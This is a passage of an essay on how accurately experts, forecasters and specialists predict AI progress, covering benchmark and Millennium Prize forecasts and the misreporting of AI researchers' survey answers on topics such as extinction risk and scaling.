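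Superforecasters' views have also changed a great deal. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and the median superforecaster on LEAP now expects it by 2047 if it comes this century. The definitions and the people are different, so the gap only roughly measures how much views have changed. But a policymaker who adopted the superforecasters' view in 2022 and didn't check again would now hold a view that few of them seem to share. AI specialists have the better record on benchmark scores over the next year or two, but no group has a record yet on the long-term risks that most of the argument is about.

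### Counting the surprises

In the tournament, the domain experts gave the actual result on MATH about 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratio was about 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If these were four independent tests, a reader who began by trusting the two groups equally could multiply the ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts are the better guides to such questions.

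But the four results were not independent. They all came out high because LLMs improved faster than people expected in 2022, and anyone who had foreseen that would have done well on all of them. If the four results amount to a single test, the odds are nearer to 3 to 1. The true odds are probably between that and the higher figure, but closer to 3 to 1.

The other comparisons add less evidence than they seem to. Steinhardt's contest also used MATH and MMLU, so it partly recorded the same surprise. Epoch AI's survey, LEAP and Todd's comparison all cover 2025 and 2026, and Todd took several of his questions from LEAP. The whole benchmark record may reflect only two events, the jump in LLMs' abilities after 2021 and the faster trend since 2024. Forecasters underestimated both, but that is not strong evidence that they will underestimate the next one, especially as those who know about the first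 two may now overcorrect.

The neuroscientist's friends may therefore be too cautious in forecasting whether AI will learn from few examples, as AI specialists often have been in forecasting test scores. A listener could reasonably put the chance a little higher than they do. But most of the scored forecasts were for one to three years ahead, on tests that developers were working hard to pass, and none of the questions was about how many examples a system needs.

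## Judging AI from one's own specialty

An expert who forecasts AI as a whole has to combine what she knows with a lot of secondhand information. One proposal is to ask experts only about what they know firsthand, so a computer vision specialist would report on vision and a mathematician on mathematics, and someone else would combine the reports. People have learned a lot from such reports about what AI systems get right and wrong, but much less about how soon the systems will improve.

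### Hanson's question

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson suggested asking people who had spent twenty years in one subfield of AI how far it had come in that time, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level abilities. Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, estimated that methods based on probability had covered 5–10% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at a conference roughly agreed. He kept asking people at talks and workshops until 2017. He wanted them to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can draw the boundaries around the areas that did well.

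Respondents don't have to name a date, because the fraction implies one. If a subfield covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years at that pace. *T* of those years have already passed, which leaves

years left = *T*/*f* − *T* = *T*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

With *T* = 20, an answer of 5% means that 380 years remain, and 10% means that 180 remain. The table applies the formula to some of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

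| Subfield | Who answered | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |

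When the fraction is small, a slight change in it moves the date by a century or more. An answer of 6% leaves 313 years and an answer of 4% leaves 480, but probably no one can tell 4% of the way to human-level reasoning from 6%.

The answers are also partly forecasts. A robotics researcher has seen first-hand how much robot grasping has improved over the past twenty years. To say what fraction of the way to human-level grasping this is, she must estimate how much further there is to go.

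### 372 years or 36

In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a version of Hanson's question. Respondents judged progress over the time they had worked in their subfield. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) later applied the formula to both sets of answers and counted the years from 2020.

| Whose answers | Median years left from 2020 |
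|---|---|
| The roughly 15 experts Hanson asked | 372 |
| All 2016 respondents (107 usable answers) | 36 |
| 2016 respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield (8) | 142 |
| 2016 respondents with at least 10 years (38) | 86 |
| 2016 respondents with less than 10 years (69) | 24 |
| 2016 respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 |
| 2016 respondents who named a narrower subfield | 44 |

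Katja Grace had already noticed a similar conflict in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015). Researchers who named a date for human-level AI put it thirty or forty years away, while the answers from Hanson's respondents implied centuries. One explanation she offered was that people who name a date imagine the work going to plan and are too optimistic, as they are about their own projects, whereas people who look back over twenty years have to reckon with how slow progress was. If so, Hanson's method should be more reliable. But she also suggested that his sample was small and that people talking to him may have drifted towards his view.

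The 2016 survey included both kinds of question, and both gave a median of 2056. The type of question therefore probably doesn't explain why the answers Hanson collected implied a much longer wait, and who answered seems to matter more. However, AI Impacts adds that other ways of asking for a date gave less consistent results.

Experience made the biggest difference. AI Impacts doesn't report how long respondents had spent in their subfields on average, but suppose it was five years for those with less than ten years' experience and 25 for the veterans. Counting from 2016, when they answered, the newcomers' median was 28 years, which gives 5/(5 + 28), or about 15%. The veterans' median was 146 years, and 25/(25 + 146) is also about 15%. So on these assumptions, both groups thought their subfield had come about 15% of the way during their time in it, though the veterans had been there five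 times as long.

AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, and 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up. It also suggests that newcomers may overrate what they have seen. A third possibility is that people say something like "15%" whatever period they have in mind, in which case the formula would mostly measure how long they have been in the job.

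The choice of subfields matters too. Hanson asked about analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 sample named. The 2016 respondents who judged machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date for reaching human level than those who judged one part of it, although the field can hardly reach human level before its parts do.

### Steady pace and separate subfields

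The formula assumes that a subfield will continue at its average pace. Suppose instead that each decade covers twice as much ground as the one before, and that the last two decades together covered 5% of the distance to human level. The more recent decade then covered 3.3%, and the next four would cover 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%. The subfield would reach human level in just under 40 years instead of 380. Hanson's question about acceleration was therefore at least as important as his question about distance.

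His later respondents gave some warning of faster progress. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012, but in 2015 and 2016 three people did, in data analysis, language and robotics. All three said it had begun only in the previous few years, so it would barely affect a twenty-year average.

Since then, the pace of progress has been very uneven. In mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, AI systems still struggled with high-school problems in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, they were solving problems intended to be solvable only by top human experts.

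AI Impacts also assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level, as if subfields progressed independently. LLMs instead advanced many of them at once. Cardie's answer implied human-level language processing in 2093, and Henry Kautz's 2016 figure of 10% for language implies 2196. Neither date looks plausible now. Physical skills could still take far longer, which matters much more to someone asking about plumbing than to someone asking about contracts.

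The ranking of fields in Hanson's answers has held up better than the dates. Cardie's estimate of the pace of progress in language was more than twenty times Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping, and AI has since advanced most visibly in language.

### Four mathematicians in 2024

Hanson's respondents at least worked on AI. A mathematician who judges how well AI does mathematics knows the task as well as anyone, but usually knows much less about how developers train the systems.

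Epoch AI interviewed four mathematicians in late 2024, around the launch of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Three of them, Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, have won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The fourth, Evan Chen, is an expert on Olympiad problems.

Their comments on existing systems were specific. Tao said that a system could produce plausible strategies for a hard problem but learned nothing useful when one of them failed. This was partly because mathematicians publish their best proofs and not their failed attempts, so the systems had few examples of anyone recovering from a mistake. Tao also pointed out that many research areas have only about a dozen relevant papers. Borcherds thought AI was close to being able to translate a large part of human mathematics into code that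 software can check. Tao expected mathematicians to be explaining their proofs to such software within about five years.

They were more tentative about dates. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in "about ten years or so". He was sure it would take more than one year and almost sure it would take less than a hundred. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, because mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working alongside it. He agreed that full automation might be possible within a decade if someone paid for the equivalent of a Manhattan Project.

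AI researchers were more cautious about famous open problems. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate was that AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, in about 2054. The same survey's combined forecast was that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. The two dates can be consistent, because people haven't solved these problems either.

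In 2025 the LEAP panel considered an easier version, in which AI either solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assists in solving one. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. Individual experts differed much more. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

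### What happened next

Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 40% and 94% scores may not come from quite the same test, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems in "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)" (June 2026).

Open problems came next. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians. By late November, there were claims about three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Most of the evidence for these claims rests on Lean, software that checks every logical step of a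 proof written as code.

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | State of the checking in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean proof public, but it does not match the written paper |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI's committee of five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November; the written proof is unpublished |
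| Riemann hypothesis, on how prime numbers are spread (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with the AI model Claude) | 20 November | Lean proof exists; reports conflict on outside checks |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | No outside check; part of the supporting computation is unreleased |

Two Hindustan Times articles conflict over a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that nobody outside the team has yet confirmed that the code states the real problem. It also cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

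None of the claims has won a prize. The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize money. The Yang–Mills result covers only the first half of that problem.

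If even one of these proofs of a full problem is correct, the AI researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late, and LEAP's forecast of 10% by 2027 would get a poor Brier score of 0.81. A panelist who expected the question to resolve only on official acceptance would have had a better reason to give a low probability, since the Clay Institute's rules don't allow acceptance before late 2028.

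The mathematicians' forecasts were better than those of people who publish on AI. Borcherds' ten-year forecast was for AI overtaking humans at research in general, which looks harder than solving one famous problem, yet his date was some twenty years earlier than the AI researchers' median. Tao's forecast may turn out to be literally right. Alpöge says that he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis before Claude "far outpaced" him, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. This is close to the collaboration Tao expected to come first, though he can hardly have expected it to get this far by 2026.

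Epoch AI chose only four people, all eminent and willing to talk about AI, so their views don't show that mathematicians in general are good at forecasting it. Borcherds also drew his optimism from chess rather than mathematics. He remembered strong players telling him, twenty or thirty years earlier, that computers would soon stop improving because they didn't understand the game.

Tao's remarks about failed attempts are a better example of what a mathematician's training adds. He described a real weakness and its cause more precisely than most AI researchers could have. But how long the weakness would last depended on how AI models were trained. In its write-up, Epoch AI mentions a way round it that none of the four had brought up, which was to train models by reinforcement learning, so that they improve through trial and error instead of only imitating published proofs. OpenAI had already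 used this to train a model called o1. Anyone who knew that had reason to expect the weakness to shrink soon, even if they couldn't follow a research paper in mathematics.

### Biologists, too late and too early

Biologists have made a similar mistake about written tests. For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters predicted when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030. The Institute and a partner organisation ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

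Being wrong by five years or more about something so close to the present is a different error from making a bad long-range forecast. Many of the participants may not have known what the newest systems could do, and an afternoon spent using one might have helped them more than any amount of further thought about the future.

A later survey found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with LLMs from mid-2025 as well. The table shows the median forecast of how many would complete all three main tasks.

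| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. Most of their error had little to do with AI. They greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed without it, predicting almost a third. People who have done a procedure hundreds of times may forget how many ways it can go wrong. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI differed by 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters and 15 for the whole sample, though subtracting medians is only a rough guide to how much help people expected from AI.

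With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions. Still, the result is a reason to expect less from a specialist's judgement, even of how difficult her own work is. She knows what is hard for a trained colleague, which isn't the same as what is hard for a beginner or a machine.

The two surveys also show that biologists' forecasts can't be corrected simply by moving their dates earlier. That would have helped in the first survey, which asked about a written test, but it would have made their forecasts for the trial, which involved hands-on work, even worse. Experts who treat progress on written tests as progress in hands-on work will tend to expect too much of AI.

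### One's own job

People might also misjudge AI at their own work because few like to think that a machine could replace them. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines could take over several occupations, and they gave later dates for "AI researcher" than for truck driver or retail salesperson. Vanity could explain the later dates, but they could also be right. Finding out would take a survey that compares what people say about their own job with what well-informed outsiders say about it.

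Anthropic's (2026) survey of about 9,700 Claude users, launched in April, leaves the same doubt. According to The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*, newcomers in their first year put the share of their tasks that AI could already do about 10 percentage points higher than veterans of 15 years or more did. Respondents also worried more about junior colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own. The veterans may be overrating themselves, or they may do more of the work that AI does badly. They may also know their jobs better, which would make their estimates more credible.

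Anthropic's staff show no sign of protecting their jobs in this way. In an October 2026 report, the company compared a poll of 1,334 employees with a Morning Consult survey of 10,980 US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 内部调查* that the median employee expected AI to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of that year.

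Employees who say this aren't predicting their own redundancy, though, since 95% of the staff also expected the company to have more employees within a year. Anthropic sells Claude in a market where a company's value depends heavily on what people expect of future AI. Its staff may sincerely hold a belief they picked up from an employer that profits from it. Anthropic also designed the comparison and chose to publish it.

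Different kinds of work explain only a little of the gap. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that US workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to do 33% of their work, and the regular AI users among them expected 40%. Moving from the average worker to a technical worker who regularly uses AI therefore closes 12 of the 47 points between US workers and Anthropic's staff. The other 35 must have other causes, such as earlier access to new models, larger budgets for using them, or the company's culture.

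About a quarter of both staff and the public thought that an existing AI system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if better access to AI explained this difference, the two groups would also disagree about what AI can do now.

That argument is hasty because employees often try unreleased models and learn more from them about next year's products than about today's. People can also give similar percentages for very different reasons. An engineer may have watched Claude attempt a study, while a member of the public may be guessing. The survey is good evidence that people inside one leading company expect much faster improvement than people outside it. It doesn't show whether they are right, but the forecast for 2027 will soon provide a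 test.

### What only a specialist can check

A mathematician's judgement matters most after an AI system has produced a result. Lean can confirm that code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the intended problem and not an easier one that resembles it. Anders Hansen and his colleagues at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

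The five physicists who examined the Yang–Mills result did a similar job. They checked that about a million lines of code addressed the right problem, but admitted that they did not fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language. OpenAI, which convened the committee, has not released that proof, so other mathematicians can't yet study the argument.

Specialists can also say whether a result matters. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban could have completed the proof by the 1990s. An outsider who knew only that AI had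 solved a decades-old problem would probably have imagined a much larger advance.

A proof of the second half of the problem, the mass gap, would matter far more to physicists. Witten guesses that one is "pretty far off" because nobody has developed a comparable set of techniques for AI to build on. He is as well placed as anyone to know that. But his guess also depends on how long AI systems will keep needing such techniques, which a physicist has no special knowledge of. A listener could instead ask him which partial results would have to come first, then watch whether AI systems begin to produce them.

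## How reports of researchers' beliefs go wrong

When the neuroscientist repeats what machine-learning researchers expect of AI, she is relying on the ones she knows. They formed their own views, and perhaps an impression of what their colleagues think, and she passes on a shortened version of what she remembers them saying. Any of these steps can introduce errors, even if everyone is honest. The errors are easiest to see in surveys, where a reader can compare the report with the original question and answers.

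### What researchers think their colleagues think

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested how well researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, know what their field believes. Participants said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements, then guessed what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing one of five ranges such as 40–60%.

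| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Anonymous peer review is worth some limits on sharing papers early | 63% | 51% |
| Tests that use only text can measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
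| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 51% | 49% |

The survey's largest gap between predicted and actual opinion was about scaling, which means training the same kinds of model with more data and computing power. People expected about half the field to agree with the survey's claim about scaling, but fewer than one in five did.

Part of this gap may arise because people who have no idea tend to choose the middle range, which pulls the average guess towards 50% and makes it look wrong whenever true agreement is far from half. But this can't explain the guesses about linguistics. Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, so choosing the middle would have been right, but the average guess was at least 12 points too low.

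Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models didn't reflect what most of the field thought. Supporters of scaling had impressive results to discuss in 2022, and researchers who doubted it probably had less reason to post. Confidence also didn't make participants better at guessing the field's views. The 5% who were completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, while the slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5.

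Some of the guesses may have been more accurate than they look. Participants guessed about the whole field, but Michael and colleagues could compare the guesses only with the answers of the 327 active researchers who took part, about 5% of those eligible. Of these, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and Americans were more likely than Europeans to agree that a text-only model could understand language (61% compared with 31%). Still, the guess about scaling would be right only if researchers who didn't take part agreed almost three times as often as those who did.

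The survey closed five months before ChatGPT was released, so it is a poor guide to what NLP researchers believe now. It also shows that an accurate report of a field's beliefs can be a poor forecast. Someone who wrongly thought in 2022 that half the field believed in scaling was probably less surprised by the next few years than someone who knew the true, lower figure.

*Futures with Digital Minds* describes a similar test from early 2025. Its 67 participants estimated the chance that computer systems with subjective experience would exist by 2040, then guessed their group's median answer. The accuracy of such guesses affected their pay.

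| Group | People | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI specialists' error of 18 points is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), but the digital-minds researchers' smaller error could easily be (p = 0.14). The philosophers and other academics guessed their colleagues' views much more accurately, but this may have been luck. The average guess was between 30% and 34% in four of the five groups, even though the groups' actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Perhaps most people supposed an expert would say about a third, and this happened to be true of the philosophers' group.

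There are several possible reasons why the AI specialists guessed too low. They may have thought they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that their colleagues were too cautious. Professional pressure may discourage people from saying that digital minds could arrive soon, which would make this opinion seem rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early, and participants failed to allow for this. If so, the AI specialists could have been right about AI specialists in general and wrong only about those who answered.

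If a friend tells the neuroscientist that "nobody in the field" expects AI to learn from few examples within ten years, she has learned one person's guess about what other people believe. She would do better to ask what the friend expects.

### When the question changes on the way

Even a careful organisation can misreport answers that it collected itself. The Forecasting Research Institute reported LEAP's 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as a probability, but the figure was a forecast of the panel's own future vote.

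Nobody can convert that 23% into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how panelists expected the votes to split. Suppose a panelist thinks that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that nobody will otherwise. Her forecast of 23% then means she gives rapid progress a 29% chance, since 0.8 × 0.29 is about 0.23. But if she expects people to read the descriptions differently, so that 20% of the panel chooses "rapid" even when progress is slower, the same forecast means she gives it only a 5% chance, since 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23.

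The vote was also about which of three scenarios would best match reality. The lowest, "slow", describes considerable progress, but it would still be the closest match if AI stalled completely. The average expert's 28% for "slow" therefore includes cases where AI does much less than that scenario describes.

Before anyone corrected the mistake, one of the participating forecasters cited the figures as probabilities in an online argument and told a sceptic to raise his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030. The sceptic looked up the question, and the forecaster admitted misreading it and withdrew most of the argument. Readers could catch the error only because the Institute had published the full text of its questions.

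A summary can also mislead when all its numbers are right. In February 2026, the Institute reported when LEAP's members expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with a baseline superforecasters set in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, the Institute called superforecasters the most bullish group about progress in automated forecasting.

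Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the full report gives reasons, omitted from the post, for the early dates. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. The Institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass by luck. A superforecaster who said 2028 may have based that date as much on these flaws in the test as on how good the systems would be.

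Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an obvious interest in this interpretation. The blog post also did say that people disagreed about what the milestone would mean. But the omission is real, as anyone can check by comparing the post with the report. A reader of the post alone would probably conclude that superforecasters expect AI to outdo them in 2028, which some of them explicitly denied.

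### "Half of AI researchers"

Since 2023, people have often repeated that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The claim comes from a survey AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

The survey included three questions about extinction or similar outcomes. In one, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, then estimate how likely various long-run effects on humanity were. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5%. While 48% of respondents said 10% or more, a quarter said 0%. A headline saying "A quarter of AI researchers see no chance of an extremely bad outcome"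 would have been just as accurate as the one that spread.

AI Impacts put the other two questions to smaller groups. In one group, the median probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. In the other, the median probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause the same outcome was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be random variation between the two groups, or that a more specific story may seem more probable. Either way, a journalist could halve or double the reported median by choosing a different question.

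Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* counts 149 answers to the first of these questions and 162 to the second, which asked about losing control. It also quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who found that only 81 people gave a probability of 10% or more. Since 81 is half of 162, the famous "half" almost certainly comes from the second question.

The claim changed as people repeated it. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) quotes a New York Times article in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, compared the respondents to the engineers who built an aeroplane. A later version appears on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of warnings from AI scientists.

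| Who | Wording | What the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harari, Harris and Raskin, quoted by Stuff | "Half of those surveyed" saw a 10% or greater chance | Only 162 of the 738 respondents answered this question |
| Harris, quoted by Techdirt | 50% thought there was "a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES" | Leaves out disempowerment, which people could survive |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 48% of respondents among "738 attendees" | Turns authors into attendees and leaves out the assumption about what machines can do |
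| The version Techdirt attacks | "Half of all AI researchers" | Extends the answers to a whole profession |

The aeroplane comparison also changes the meaning of the survey's results. Engineers who doubt an aeroplane have examined it and know how similar ones have failed, whereas the respondents were guessing about machines nobody had built.

### Is 81 people too few?

Techdirt calls the claim false and gives the number 81 as one of its main reasons, but this is the weaker part of its case. AI Impacts chose at random which respondents saw which question, so those who answered should resemble the rest. With 162 answers, the margin of error for a result of 50% is about 8 percentage points either way. AI Impacts has since explained that it sends most questions to only a fraction of respondents so that it can ask more questions overall. In its 2023 survey, 96% of those who saw a typical question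 answered it.

The 83% who never took part are a bigger problem. Among everyone invited, the share who would have answered 10% or more could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the nonparticipants would have, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 2022 answers alone don't rule either out.

AI Impacts has some evidence from 2023 that narrows the range. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very capable machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. So the median didn't come from people who cared deeply about the danger responding in greater numbers. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia also responded less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk.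 A small informal poll suggested that perhaps one in ten non-respondents had declined because of their opinions.

This evidence suggests that a typical author at these conferences would, if asked, give a probability of several per cent. "Half of AI researchers" is still too broad a description, because most people who work on AI don't publish at NeurIPS or ICML. Techdirt is right that we can't generalise from two conferences to hundreds of thousands of others.

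A number on a questionnaire may not reflect a belief. In 2022, AI Impacts told respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their current best guesses. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes it as odd that researchers showed so little alarm in public if half of them gave a 10% chance of catastrophe. A comment under the post argues that researchers will supply a number when asked, even if they had no such probability in mind. People unused to probabilities may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller.

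AI Impacts agrees that these numbers are rough, but argues that they still refute a different rumour, that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. This seems right, because it takes much less precision to show that many researchers don't dismiss a danger than to show how large they think it is. Michael and colleagues also found that 36% of NLP researchers thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

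### Five per cent of what?

It is easy to confuse the share of researchers who expect an outcome with the probability researchers give it. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% means the researcher in the middle gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect one. The average chance in 2022 was higher, at 14%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

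News reports of the 2023 survey can confuse the share of researchers who hold a view with the probability those researchers give an outcome. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reports that a majority thought there was a 5% chance that AI could pose an existential threat, and that nearly 58% agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences. The 58% figure appears to count everyone who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so it would include someone who was 95% sure the outcome wouldn't happen.

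Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* separates the share of respondents from the probability they gave, reporting that half gave a probability of 5% or more. But it objects to how AI Impacts framed the question. A reader who saw only one of these headlines would have concluded either that researchers expect a serious chance of disaster or that a misleading survey had made it look that way.

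### What 76% of respondents doubted

People have misreported a finding that sceptics of AI progress like to cite in a similar way. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research, which included a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In arguments, people restate this as "most experts think LLMs won't lead to AGI", and some listeners then infer that most experts think AGI is far away.

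The respondents weren't asked when AGI would arrive, so the 76% would include both a researcher who expects it by 2032, after one more important idea, and one who expects it in 2150. Respondents may also have meant different things by AGI, and "current approaches" covers more than LLMs.

Researchers can doubt that scaling is enough and still be impressed by it. In the 2022 NLP survey, only 17% thought that scaling existing techniques would solve every important problem, but 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Respondents to the AAAI survey may hold a similar combination of views. An outsider who hears only the 76% figure could easily conclude that researchers consider LLMs a dead end, which is a much stronger opinion.

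The survey's date also matters, because "current approaches" meant the methods of early 2025, when developers had only recently begun to train LLMs to reason at length by trial and error. A respondent may have regarded this training as more scaling or as the new idea that was missing. We therefore can't tell from progress since then whether the 76% were mistaken. Repeating the figure in late 2026 as if "current" still meant the same methods makes it even harder to interpret.

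As with the extinction claim, why the 475 people responded also matters, because a researcher with strong opinions about scaling is more likely than an indifferent one to fill in a questionnaire about it.

### What laboratory staff "privately believe"

Claims about survey results are at least based on a questionnaire. When a claim is about what people at the leading AI companies privately believe, readers often can't tell what question was asked, if any, how many people the claim is based on, or who they are. Such claims reach the public through friends, journalists, investors and former employees, who each hear from only some of the staff.

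Outsiders can badly misjudge what a company's researchers believe, because they hear only from those who choose to talk. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 think that disaster is likely. If a fifth of the alarmed researchers talk to outsiders, and only 1% of the others do, outsiders will hear from ten alarmed people and about ten who aren't. They will conclude that about half the company is alarmed, when the true figure is 5%. Outsiders could overestimate the number of enthusiasts in the same way, if enthusiasts are more likely to hint at what the next model will do.

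In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about the danger of AI. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, supported him in a public post. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control.

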